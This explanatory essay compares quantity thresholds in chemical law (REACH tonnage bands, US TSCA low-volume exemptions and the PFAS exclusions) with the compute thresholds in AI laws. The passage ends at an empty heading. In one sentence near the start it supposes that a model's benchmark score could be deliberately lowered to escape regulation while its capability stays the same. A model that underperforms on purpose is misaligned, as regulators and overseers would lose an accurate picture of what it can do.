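# Quantity thresholds in chemical and environmental law as precedents for AI compute thresholds

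## What a quantity threshold is, and where chemical, environmental and AI law use one

A quantity threshold is an amount that triggers a legal duty once it is reached. Chemical and environmental laws, which set thresholds in units such as pounds, tonnes or megawatts, have used them since the 1970s. In 2023 governments began to set thresholds for artificial intelligence, based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

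American law on toxic releases sets a reporting threshold of 25,000 pounds processed in a year for most listed chemicals. A factory that processes 24,000 pounds of such a chemical files no report on it, while one that processes 26,000 pounds must, though the chemical itself is the same. Because the law counts pounds processed rather than pounds released, the smaller factory could release a tenth of its chemical into the air and stay off the public register, while the larger one would have to file even if it released almost nothing. Someone ranking the two factories by danger would use a different measure, but Congress had decent reasons for choosing pounds processed.

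Similar thresholds appear throughout chemical and environmental law. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires a company to register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) offers a shorter review to companies that will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year. The EU's permit rules for plants that burn fuel set a threshold of 50 megawatts of installed heat capacity, and American air permits often depend on how many tons of pollutant a plant could emit.

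### Hazard, exposure, potency and risk

Four terms are central to this field. Hazard is the harm a thing can do. Exposure is how much of it reaches people or nature. Risk combines the two. A drum of solvent in a sealed store has the same hazard as one leaking into a stream, but poses much less risk. Potency is hazard per unit of quantity, which is why the law controls a gram of botulinum toxin but not a gram of table salt.

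Very roughly, then, the expected harm from a chemical is

quantity × the share that reaches someone × potency.

A regulator who knew a substance's quantity, its potency and the share that reaches people would hardly need a threshold. For a new substance, the regulator usually knows only the quantity, which is recorded on invoices. The potency is unknown until someone pays for tests, and a full cancer study in rodents takes about two years. The share that reaches people depends on how customers will use the substance. Quantity also limits exposure, because no more of the substance can escape than exists. A small quantity is therefore some evidence of a small risk, though poor evidence where potency is extreme.

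AI regulators have even less information to start from, because before training there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting from quantity here too. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is easy to work out. Developers will estimate it before training anyway, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Outsiders can check it too, since a company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and a developer may be able to lower a model's benchmark score to stay out of scope without making it less capable.

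California has put much the same reasoning into law. The California Department of Technology must review the state's AI definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria concern whether the law is workable, not how dangerous a model is.

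Another reason to use a compute threshold is fairness, or at least politics. Computing costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without naming them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price for chips and excluded the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

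The weak point is the link from quantity to harm. Heim and Koessler describe three correlations: more compute goes with lower "loss" (a measure of a model's prediction errors), lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these links is tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The second link can be uneven. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, early models in the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. The article responds that an exactly right answer is often what matters.

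The analogy with chemicals is therefore imperfect, because tonnage is mostly a proxy for exposure and compute is mostly a proxy for hazard. The tonnage of a substance limits how much of it could be released, while compute is a rough indication of what a model might be able to do. Compute also carries some information about exposure if Heim and Koessler are right that people use more capable models more widely, but that is a guess about the market, and compute doesn't physically limit the number of users.

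### Filter, scale and limit

Arguments about thresholds often go wrong because people have different jobs in mind for them.

A threshold can be a filter that triggers further inquiry. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose. The user count triggers the assessment but doesn't determine what the risks are. A filter that catches harmless cases wastes some time on paperwork, but a dangerous case it misses may get no further review.

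Thresholds can also form a scale that determines how demanding the duties are. REACH, for example, requires more test data at each higher tonnage band.

A threshold can also be a limit, which forbids going above it. A factory whose permit caps its discharge of a pollutant breaks the law when it discharges more, and no one has to show that the excess did harm. The evidence for the number therefore has to be much better.

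Nearly all the thresholds relevant to the comparison with compute are filters or scales. No compute threshold now in force forbids anyone to train or release a model. Heim and Koessler think this is right, because compute is a crude measure. In their view, it should trigger light and reversible duties, while burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for better measures, such as tests of a model's capabilities. They allow an exception for a few precautions, such as strong cybersecurity during a large training run, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, and adds that the law needs a way to update it.

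The EU's AI Act allows for mistakes in how its compute threshold classifies models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above 10^25 operations is only presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer may argue that the model cannot match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The definitions in the American state laws use only the number and allow neither adjustment.

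### Training compute and FLOP

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust these parameters a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. Each adjustment requires arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

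The laws set their thresholds by this total, not by the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s is the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, and even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, wrongly describes the thresholds as operations "per second".

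Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, or 604,800 seconds, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take one chip about 53,000 weeks, or 25,000 chips about two weeks, and 10^26 would take the same 25,000 chips about five months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

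The total can also be estimated from the model's design. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23, operations. That fits the Commission's statement that its lowest threshold corresponds to models of one billion parameters trained on large datasets.

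Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the early 2020s, and at that pace it increases tenfold in only about 20 months.

### The compute thresholds in December 2026

US Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in law, at 10^26 operations. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked it on returning to office, but three states now use the same figure. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a demanding bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A less demanding successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed. All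 three laws define a "frontier model" in nearly the same words, as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including later fine-tuning.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative), if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
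| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | All of the above, and: notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and misuse | As above |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
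| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework, file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
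| US Executive Order 14110 (history) | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training; report on the security of the model's parameters; share the results of adversarial tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |

The two later state laws have been enacted but do not yet bind anyone. Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final New York amendment to 27 March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the Illinois signature to 6 July. The deadlines for incident reports come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audit is the only real novelty among the three laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one.

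In all three states, a "large" developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Compute therefore determines which developers the American laws cover, and revenue determines how heavy their duties are. A start-up that trained a model with 10^26 operations would have to publish a short report and disclose accidents, but it would not face the heavier duties until it met the revenue test. The EU uses compute to determine both coverage and the weight of the duties.

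The EU's 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself, but its 10^23 figure comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The Commission accepts that some models above 10^23 will lack the generality to qualify and that some below it will have enough. The Commission's account of both figures predates a May 2026 amendment to the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, describes that amendment as a response to practical problems such as missing technical standards. Whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 remains in dispute.

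Penalties differ more between the EU and New York than the thresholds do. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a small amount for a company that can afford the training run.

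The table may soon be out of date. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported on 20 November that California had announced new proposals, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. They also reported that an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a minimum national standard.

Chemical regulators have had decades to learn what happens once a quantity threshold is in force, including which firms stay just below it, what it misses and who gets to change it. They had the advantage that a pound of benzene has the same effects today as it did in 1986. In contrast, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so the same 10^26 operations can train a more capable model each year. This difference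 raises the question of which parts of the chemical regulators' experience apply to compute.

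## How REACH ties testing duties to tonnage

Under REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, a company must register a substance starting at one tonne a year and supply more information about its dangers at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Each company counts only its own tonnage, so two firms selling the same chemical can have different duties.

Before REACH, testing duties depended mainly on a chemical's age. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003), which reproduces the European Commission's case for the new law, describes the earlier rules. Companies had to test any substance that came onto the market after September 1981, starting at 10 kilograms a year. The 100,106 older substances were exempt, though they made up more than 99% of the volume on sale. Authorities could demand tests on an older substance only after proving that it might pose a serious risk, which was nearly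 impossible without tests. They had selected about 140 older substances for full risk assessment and finished only a small number.

REACH moved this burden to companies. A company must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it, and the tonnage determines what the registration must contain. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the system and charges a fee that rises with the tonnage band.

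| Tonnes a year, per company | Information required | Fee for a large company registering alone (2015 tariff) | Main deadline for substances already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Annex VII, in full or in part | €1,739, or nothing with full Annex VII data | May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | Annexes VII and VIII, and a chemical safety report | €4,674 | May 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | All of the above, and testing proposals for Annex IX | €12,501 | May 2013 |
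| 1,000 or more | All of the above, and testing proposals for Annexes IX and X | €33,699 | November 2010 |

### One substance from 0.8 to 1,200 tonnes

Suppose a company makes a solid pigment that was already on the EU market before REACH. If it makes 0.8 tonnes a year, it does not have to register the pigment, although REACH's bans and restrictions on particular dangerous substances apply at any volume.

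At one tonne, the company must send ECHA a dossier that identifies the pigment, describes its uses, classifies its hazards and gives advice on safe handling. The dossier must also cover physical and chemical properties such as melting point, flammability and solubility in water. The full Annex VII set adds fairly quick biological tests of skin and eye damage, skin allergy, poisoning from a single swallowed dose, gene mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae, and how readily microbes break the substance down.

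A company can skip tests that would be pointless. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives the example of a solid that melts at 350°C. Its maker need not measure the boiling point or the vapour pressure, because Annex VII waives both tests for solids that melt above 300°C.

At 10 tonnes Annex VIII applies as well. It requires a study in which animals are dosed daily for 28 days, a screening test for effects on reproduction, further mutation tests and a short-term test on fish. The company must also write a chemical safety report explaining how it and its customers will control the risks. If the pigment is hazardous, the report must include estimates of how much of it reaches people and the environment in each use. Below 10 tonnes the company must submit information on hazard but doesn't have to carry out this assessment of risk.

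At 100 tonnes, Annex IX adds longer and more expensive studies, including 90 days of repeated dosing and tests for effects on unborn young, long-term toxicity to fish and build-up in their bodies. Under reachonline.eu's *Article 12*, a company that lacks one of these studies must submit a testing proposal, which is a plan for the study, before ordering it. ECHA examines the plan first, mainly to prevent repeated or unnecessary animal tests. Sales can continue in the meantime, so a company may lawfully sell several hundred tonnes a year of a substance whose long-term effects nobody has tested.

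At 1,000 tonnes, Annex X also requires the maker to propose a study of unborn young in a second species, a larger reproductive study that follows the offspring of dosed animals, and long-term tests on organisms in soil or sediment. ECHA can require a cancer study if people are widely exposed and earlier results give cause for concern. At 1,200 tonnes the pigment is in the highest tier, so making more of it would trigger no further standard tests.

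The fees are a small part of what companies pay, since a single long-term animal study costs far more than the highest fee. The Commission's 2003 impact assessment put the direct cost of REACH to the chemical industry at €2.3 billion over 11 years. It estimated a total of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion when the costs to firms that use chemicals were included.

A company reaches each tonnage threshold before it supplies the data required there. Article 12 obliges it to tell ECHA "immediately" what additional information it needs, but producing that information takes time. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) includes the deadlines for updates that a 2020 regulation introduced. However, SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists late updates among the difficulties that ECHA still reports.

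### Where hazard changes the scale

In the lowest tonnage band, how much a company must test also depends on the substance's likely hazards and uses. A substance that was on the market before REACH needs the full Annex VII data if it meets either of two criteria in Annex III. The first covers substances that show signs of causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or of persisting in nature and building up in living things. The second covers substances that probably belong in at least one official hazard class and are also widely dispersed in use, such as in consumer products. For a substance that meets neither, the company supplies the physical and chemical data plus whatever it already knows.

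In ECHA's worked examples, a substance in a hobby glue qualifies for the reduced set even though consumers use it, because nothing suggests that it is hazardous. A substance that probably needs a hazard label and is used in a consumer article doesn't qualify. A suspected carcinogen can qualify if it has no dispersed uses and the company has data showing that the suspicion is wrong.

The warning signs come from existing data, similar molecules and computer predictions, so a substance that nobody has studied shows fewer of them and can qualify for lighter testing simply because little is known about it. ECHA's public inventory of suspect substances helps, but a company whose substance isn't listed and shows no other warning signs has little reason to investigate further. The fee waiver for full data is a weak incentive, because €1,739 would pay for only a small part of the missing tests.

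Hazard also changed the timetable. REACH gave companies until November 2010 to register existing substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, until May 2013 at 100 tonnes and until May 2018 at one tonne. For known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins, the 2010 deadline applied from one tonne. A company making five tonnes of a known carcinogen therefore had to register seven and a half years before one making five tonnes of an ordinary solvent.

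The 2010 registration deadline also applied to substances very toxic to aquatic life, with lasting effects, if a company handled at least 100 tonnes. The UK Presidency's *REACH*, a compromise text that Britain drafted in 2005 while chairing the Council of the EU, explains why. Negotiators wanted early data on persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals, but identifying these required tests that had not been done, so they used the existing label for aquatic toxicity as a stand-in.

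A known hazard can also reduce the testing required. If experience shows that a substance burns skin, Annex VII waives the tests for eye irritation, skin allergy and poisoning by mouth. The tonnage scale is meant to fill gaps in knowledge, and another animal test on such a substance would add little.

### Why 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes

The bands are older than REACH. EU rules for new substances already required a basic set of tests at one tonne a year and more demanding ones at 100 and 1,000. The Commission's White Paper of February 2001 proposed extending these tiered requirements to older substances. It also proposed raising the threshold for the basic set to 10 tonnes and relying mostly on non-animal tests below that.

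The Commission justified the scale by saying that tonnage indicates the potential for exposure, though no toxicological finding distinguishes 9 tonnes from 11. It said the scale started at one tonne because exposure is more limited below that and because the system had to be workable. It estimated that about 30,000 existing substances were on the market at one tonne or more. Keeping the old starting point of 10 kilograms would have brought in many more, and the agency that would handle them did not yet exist.

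The tonnage thresholds changed little over the next five years of bargaining, but the duties attached to them changed a good deal. The Commission published a draft in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 responses, 42% of them from industry. Companies, some governments and foreign trade partners complained about costs, especially for low-volume chemicals. In response, the Commission dropped the safety report for the 1 to 10 tonne band and reduced the tests required for it. These changes and other concessions, such as exempting polymers from registration, lowered the estimated direct cost by more than four-fifths.

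The Commission's own scientific committee on toxicology warned that the planned animal tests would not yield enough information to avoid risks. The Commission declined to add more, citing strong public pressure to limit animal testing. That pressure, along with manufacturers' concerns about costs, reduced the data required for the lowest tonnage band.

Under the British text of 2005, only substances that met simple criteria of concern would need the full low-volume data. Because fewer substances would need it, the required data could expand to include acute toxicity, biodegradation and toxicity to algae. For the rest, companies would submit only the data they already had. The final law kept this approach, with the criteria in Annex III, but required physical and chemical data for every substance in the low-volume band. A regulator who wants more tests on the worrying cases may have to accept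 fewer on the others, which seems better than requiring only a few tests for everything.

### What the dossiers contain

Companies filed nearly 90,000 registrations over the ten-year phase-in, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. ECHA checks every dossier for completeness but checks only some for whether the information meets the legal requirements, so a filed dossier may still fall short of them.

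The law originally required such compliance checks on at least 5% of dossiers in each band. In 2020 the Commission raised this to 20%, with a deadline of 2023 for substances at 100 tonnes or more and 2027 for the rest. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, by the end of 2025. JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports that by the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 34% of registrations at 100 tonnes or more and 23% of registrations overall, so the share below 100 tonnes must have been smaller than 23%.

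ECHA's checks find many gaps in registration dossiers. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) counts 1,198 decisions from 2021 to 2025 that ordered companies to supply 6,693 missing items, an average of between five and six per decision. It also reports substantial non-compliance in many dossiers. ECHA looks for dossiers that are likely to have gaps, so these figures don't measure the failure rate across all registrations. Some of the gaps are in the tonnage bands where REACH requires the most data. In the lowest band, a dossier may be legal without any new toxicity tests.

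Britain, which copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, has had even more trouble getting the data. Its regulator, HSE, acknowledges in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that most British dossiers contain little data, because transitional rules let companies supply it later. Ranger (2026) reports in *EU REACH regulation* that the government has moved the deadlines, which depend on tonnage and hazard, from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

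The EU's attempt to revise REACH has stalled. The Commission promised a revision in 2020 and postponed it several times. In September 2025 its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, rejected a draft. That November the European Commission (2025) still told the Dutch parliament that it intended to propose a targeted revision. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose one, saying that industry needed certainty. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision, and civil society groups opposed it. One of those groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

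The tonnage bands are therefore likely to stay the same, but the data required in each band may change. Article 12 fixes the four tonnages, and only a full legislative procedure can change it. The Commission can amend the annexes, which list the required data, through a committee procedure without Parliament acting as co-legislator. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) notes that the Commission could still use this route to demand more data in the low tonnage bands. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, it was not clear which changes the Commission would pursue.

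### How lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26, and why the number of steps matters

The compute thresholds had no earlier scheme to build on. When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold of 10^26 was about five times higher and probably covered no existing model. That December, EU negotiators settled on 10^25 for the AI Act, which the Commission said at the time would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither the order nor the Act gives a reason for its figure.

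In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run at the European threshold would cost about $10 million and one at the American threshold about $104 million. Both figures include an extra 50% on the computing cost to allow for bugs and failed runs. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. His reasoning looks sound, because if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would be about 64 times the size of those of late 2023.

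Neither REACH's one-tonne threshold nor the AI threshold of 10^25 operations marks a level at which harm begins. In choosing both, lawmakers considered how many cases they would cover. For REACH, the Commission had an estimate of the number of substances above one tonne and two decades of experience with tonnage steps for new chemicals. By contrast, a compute threshold based on this year's largest models can cover a very different group of models within two years.

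AI laws also have fewer steps than REACH, with two in the EU and one in the American states. The revoked federal order had a rough equivalent of Annex III. It set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold.

The EU sets fewer compute thresholds for AI models than REACH sets tonnage thresholds for chemicals, so each one matters more. A substance just below REACH's 100-tonne threshold must still undergo the tests required at 10 tonnes, whereas a model just below 10^25 operations avoids all the EU's systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it individually. The EU's top category for models is also very broad, with the same duties applying at 10^27 operations as at 10^25. REACH's highest band has no upper limit either, but few chemicals' volumes grow a hundredfold in a few years.

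Adding steps to a compute threshold would not spread duties over time as REACH's bands do. A chemical usually takes years to go from one tonne to 1,000, and sales along the way help to pay for the next round of tests. A model can pass every compute threshold in a single training run, before its developer has earned anything from it. At full speed, 25,000 A100 chips would pass 10^23 operations in under four hours and reach 10^26 in about five months. Steps in compute would therefore sort models by their planned training compute, and a developer would have to meet all the duties up to that level at about the same time.

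Legislators would also have to decide what each new step should require. REACH uses an established series of toxicity tests, from tests on bacteria to studies across generations of animals, and assigns them to tonnage bands roughly by cost. AI evaluators have no comparable series. Deciding which test a developer should run at 10^27 but could safely skip at 10^26 would be much harder than writing the 10^27 threshold into law.

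## Exemptions for chemicals made in small volumes

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company doesn't have to register a new chemical if it makes less than one tonne of it a year. In the United States, a company can make up to 10 tonnes a year without full review, but it must first apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption and wait for approval. EPA can refuse the exemption or attach conditions.

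Some European duties apply even below one tonne. Besides the restrictions in REACH, a separate EU labelling law requires suppliers to classify hazardous substances and notify ECHA, whatever the volume. But suppliers can mostly rely on existing information, so a harmful substance that nobody has tested may carry no warning.

### How the two exemptions grew

Europe used to require companies to test new substances once volumes reached 10 kilograms a year, while competitors could sell thousands of tonnes of older substances untested. It was therefore often cheapest to keep using an old chemical, and the European Commission thought the rule discouraged companies from developing the safer substitutes it wanted.

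REACH raised the threshold for new substances from 10 kilograms to a tonne and extended it to older ones. Regulators stopped receiving data on new chemicals made in amounts between those two figures, but they gained data on the far larger volume of older chemicals. This seems better overall, except for the few chemicals that are dangerous in gram quantities.

The American exemption began in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms a year. EPA (1995) raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms, arguing that smaller volumes generally mean less exposure. The agency had also reviewed many substances made in amounts between the two limits and found very few that were significantly riskier than those already exempt. EPA also wanted to save money and expected the rule, which created a second exemption as well, to save the government $2.5 million to $3.1 million a year and industry $0.4 million to $0.7 million.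 These estimates assumed 2,000 submissions a year and covered only the savings EPA could quantify. Most eligible chemicals would also clear review at least 60 days sooner.

EPA estimated that raising the limit tenfold, to 10,000 kilograms a year, could expose many more people. An average of 12 workers handled a chemical when customers processed up to 1,000 kilograms a year, compared with 141 when they processed up to 10,000. A fragrance ingredient made at the new limit could reach 76 million shampoo users. The concentration in each bottle doesn't depend on how much the factory makes, so ten times as many people could receive the same dose. In the worst case EPA modelled, a single site processing 10,000 kilograms could raise the chemical's concentration in a stream to 5.2 parts per million. The volume limit alone could not rule out serious harm, and EPA relied on its review of each application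 to identify chemicals that might cause it.

The second exemption created in 1995 had no volume limit and covered chemicals with low releases and exposures, which EPA called a more direct gauge of risk than volume. An applicant had to show, among other things, that consumers would have no direct contact with the chemical and that its concentration in surface water would normally stay below one part per billion. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 107 applications for this exemption and 13,267 for the low-volume one. The low-volume exemption had existed for ten years longer, but the ratio has stayed close to a hundred to one since 2016. A company knows how many kilograms it plans to make, but proving low exposure takes work and may fail.

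### An American application, step by step

Suppose a company wants to make 4,000 kilograms a year of a new dye for industrial coatings. The exemption procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*. The company sends EPA the dye's chemical identity, impurities, by-products, physical properties and intended uses, along with a description of the manufacturing site. It must also submit any test data it has, but it doesn't have to run new tests.

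EPA assesses the dye as if the company were making the full 10,000 kilograms, unless the company ticks a box that binds it to 4,000. The lower figure makes approval easier but becomes a legal limit. The company may leave out how much dye workers will breathe in or how much will reach rivers if it doesn't know. EPA then generally assumes exposures higher than those of the most exposed people, so the company has a good reason to find out the actual amounts.

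EPA checks the application for completeness, which takes two or three days, and then has 30 days to review it. It refuses the exemption if the dye, its impurities or its breakdown products may cause serious illness or significant environmental damage under the expected conditions of use. It also refuses if it can't settle a question about toxicity or exposure in time. The company can then propose stricter controls in a new application or submit a full premanufacture notice, which EPA has 90 days to review.

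Until January 2025, a company could start production if EPA did not respond within 30 days. Now it has to wait for approval. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that EPA was still exceeding the 30-day limit in 2026. EPA (2025) had already reported raising its output of low-volume risk assessments from 15 a month to 53.

An approved company must keep to the uses, controls and, with some flexibility, the sites in its application. It must tell industrial customers about these restrictions and stop supplying any customer that ignores them, unless the customer promises in writing to comply. If it learns something that suggests the dye shouldn't qualify, it must tell EPA within 15 working days. The exemption has no expiry date, but EPA can withdraw it. A company that acted in good faith may then keep producing if it files a full notice within 15 days.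 EPA said in 1995 that it had not revoked any exemptions in the nine years since the scheme began.

A second company that wants to make the same dye needs its own exemption. EPA must consider the combined volume and can approve the second exemption only if the total exposure and release would not pose an unreasonable risk. If the combined total is the only obstacle, EPA asks the first company to confirm within 21 days that it has started production or will do so within a year of the end of its own review period. Otherwise the first company must give up its exemption, so a company can't block a competitor by holding an exemption it doesn't use. Under REACH, by contrast, ten unrelated companies could each make 900 kilograms of the same substance, and none would have to register it.

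### How often EPA says yes

Between June 2016 and 1 April 2025, EPA granted 1,966 exemptions and denied 358, and applicants withdrew 175 applications, according to the agency's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. These figures cover every type of exemption, but 96% of the applications received were for low-volume exemptions. EPA received 2,563 low-volume applications, including requests to modify existing exemptions, and 2,385 full premanufacture notices. Companies now use the low-volume exemption at least as often as the full review to bring a new chemical to market.

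EPA's refusal rate for these exemptions has varied widely. The agency granted 515 and denied two in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 combined, then granted 156 and denied 119 in fiscal 2022. The criteria in the regulation had not changed. The mix of chemicals may have, but a difference this large suggests that the refusal rate depends heavily on how strictly officials apply the criteria.

### The PFAS exemptions

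Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a large family of fluorinated chemicals, many of which last for years in soil, water and the human body. EPA granted low-volume exemptions for more than 600 of them.

An annual limit works badly for these chemicals because they don't break down, so each year's release adds to all the earlier ones. A company producing at the limit of 10,000 kilograms a year for 20 years will have made 200 tonnes. The exemptions also add up across the family. Six hundred of them at that limit would permit 6,000 tonnes a year, although the real figure is probably much lower because exemptions from before 1995 kept the old limit unless their holders reapplied. American law on toxic releases deals with persistence by setting much lower thresholds for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals.

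In April 2021, EPA (2021) announced a stricter policy for new PFAS applications and asked companies to give up the exemptions they already had. An earlier request, in 2016, had persuaded companies to withdraw more than half of 82 exemptions for long-chain PFAS. The 2021 request was less successful. EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program*, a web page last updated in September 2026, lists 58 withdrawals, 35 of them by two companies, Solvay and Daikin. The most recent withdrawal was in March 2024.

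The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, pointed out that a company that kept its exemptions faced no consequences. *Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, asked EPA to cancel about 600 of them. EPA declined to revoke them as a group but said it would consider revocation case by case.

EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), a rule in force since 17 January 2025, makes every PFAS ineligible for new exemptions, and EPA now rejects applications for PFAS without reviewing them. The rule defines PFAS by three molecular structures, so a chemist can tell whether a substance is covered without testing it.

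EPA argued that it couldn't expect to establish in 30 days that a PFAS was safe enough, because data were scarce and the chemistry was complicated, but it did not claim that all PFAS are dangerous. It had found all eight PFAS applications reviewed since 2021 ineligible. A company with a new PFAS can still file a full notice, which EPA estimated would cost about $61,000 more. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Finalizes Changes to the New Chemicals Regulations Under the TSCA* (2024) records the office's concern that the proposal underestimated the effect on small businesses. EPA expected the whole rule to cost three small firms more than 1% of their revenue.

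The rule for other PBT chemicals is less strict. EPA refuses an exemption only if it expects releases and potentially unreasonable exposures, so a PBT chemical that stays inside sealed equipment in a semiconductor plant could still qualify. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA had to exclude all PBT chemicals. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge on 26 August 2026 in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges held that the statute allows exemptions for "any new chemical substance" and lets EPA decide case by case. The exclusion of PFAS was not at issue.

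Both exclusions therefore survived the challenge, and the older PFAS exemptions remain valid unless their holders withdraw them or EPA revokes them. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, describes a Senate draft bill that would write a modified low-volume exemption into the statute, but nobody had introduced it by mid-2026.

### Relief for smaller AI developers

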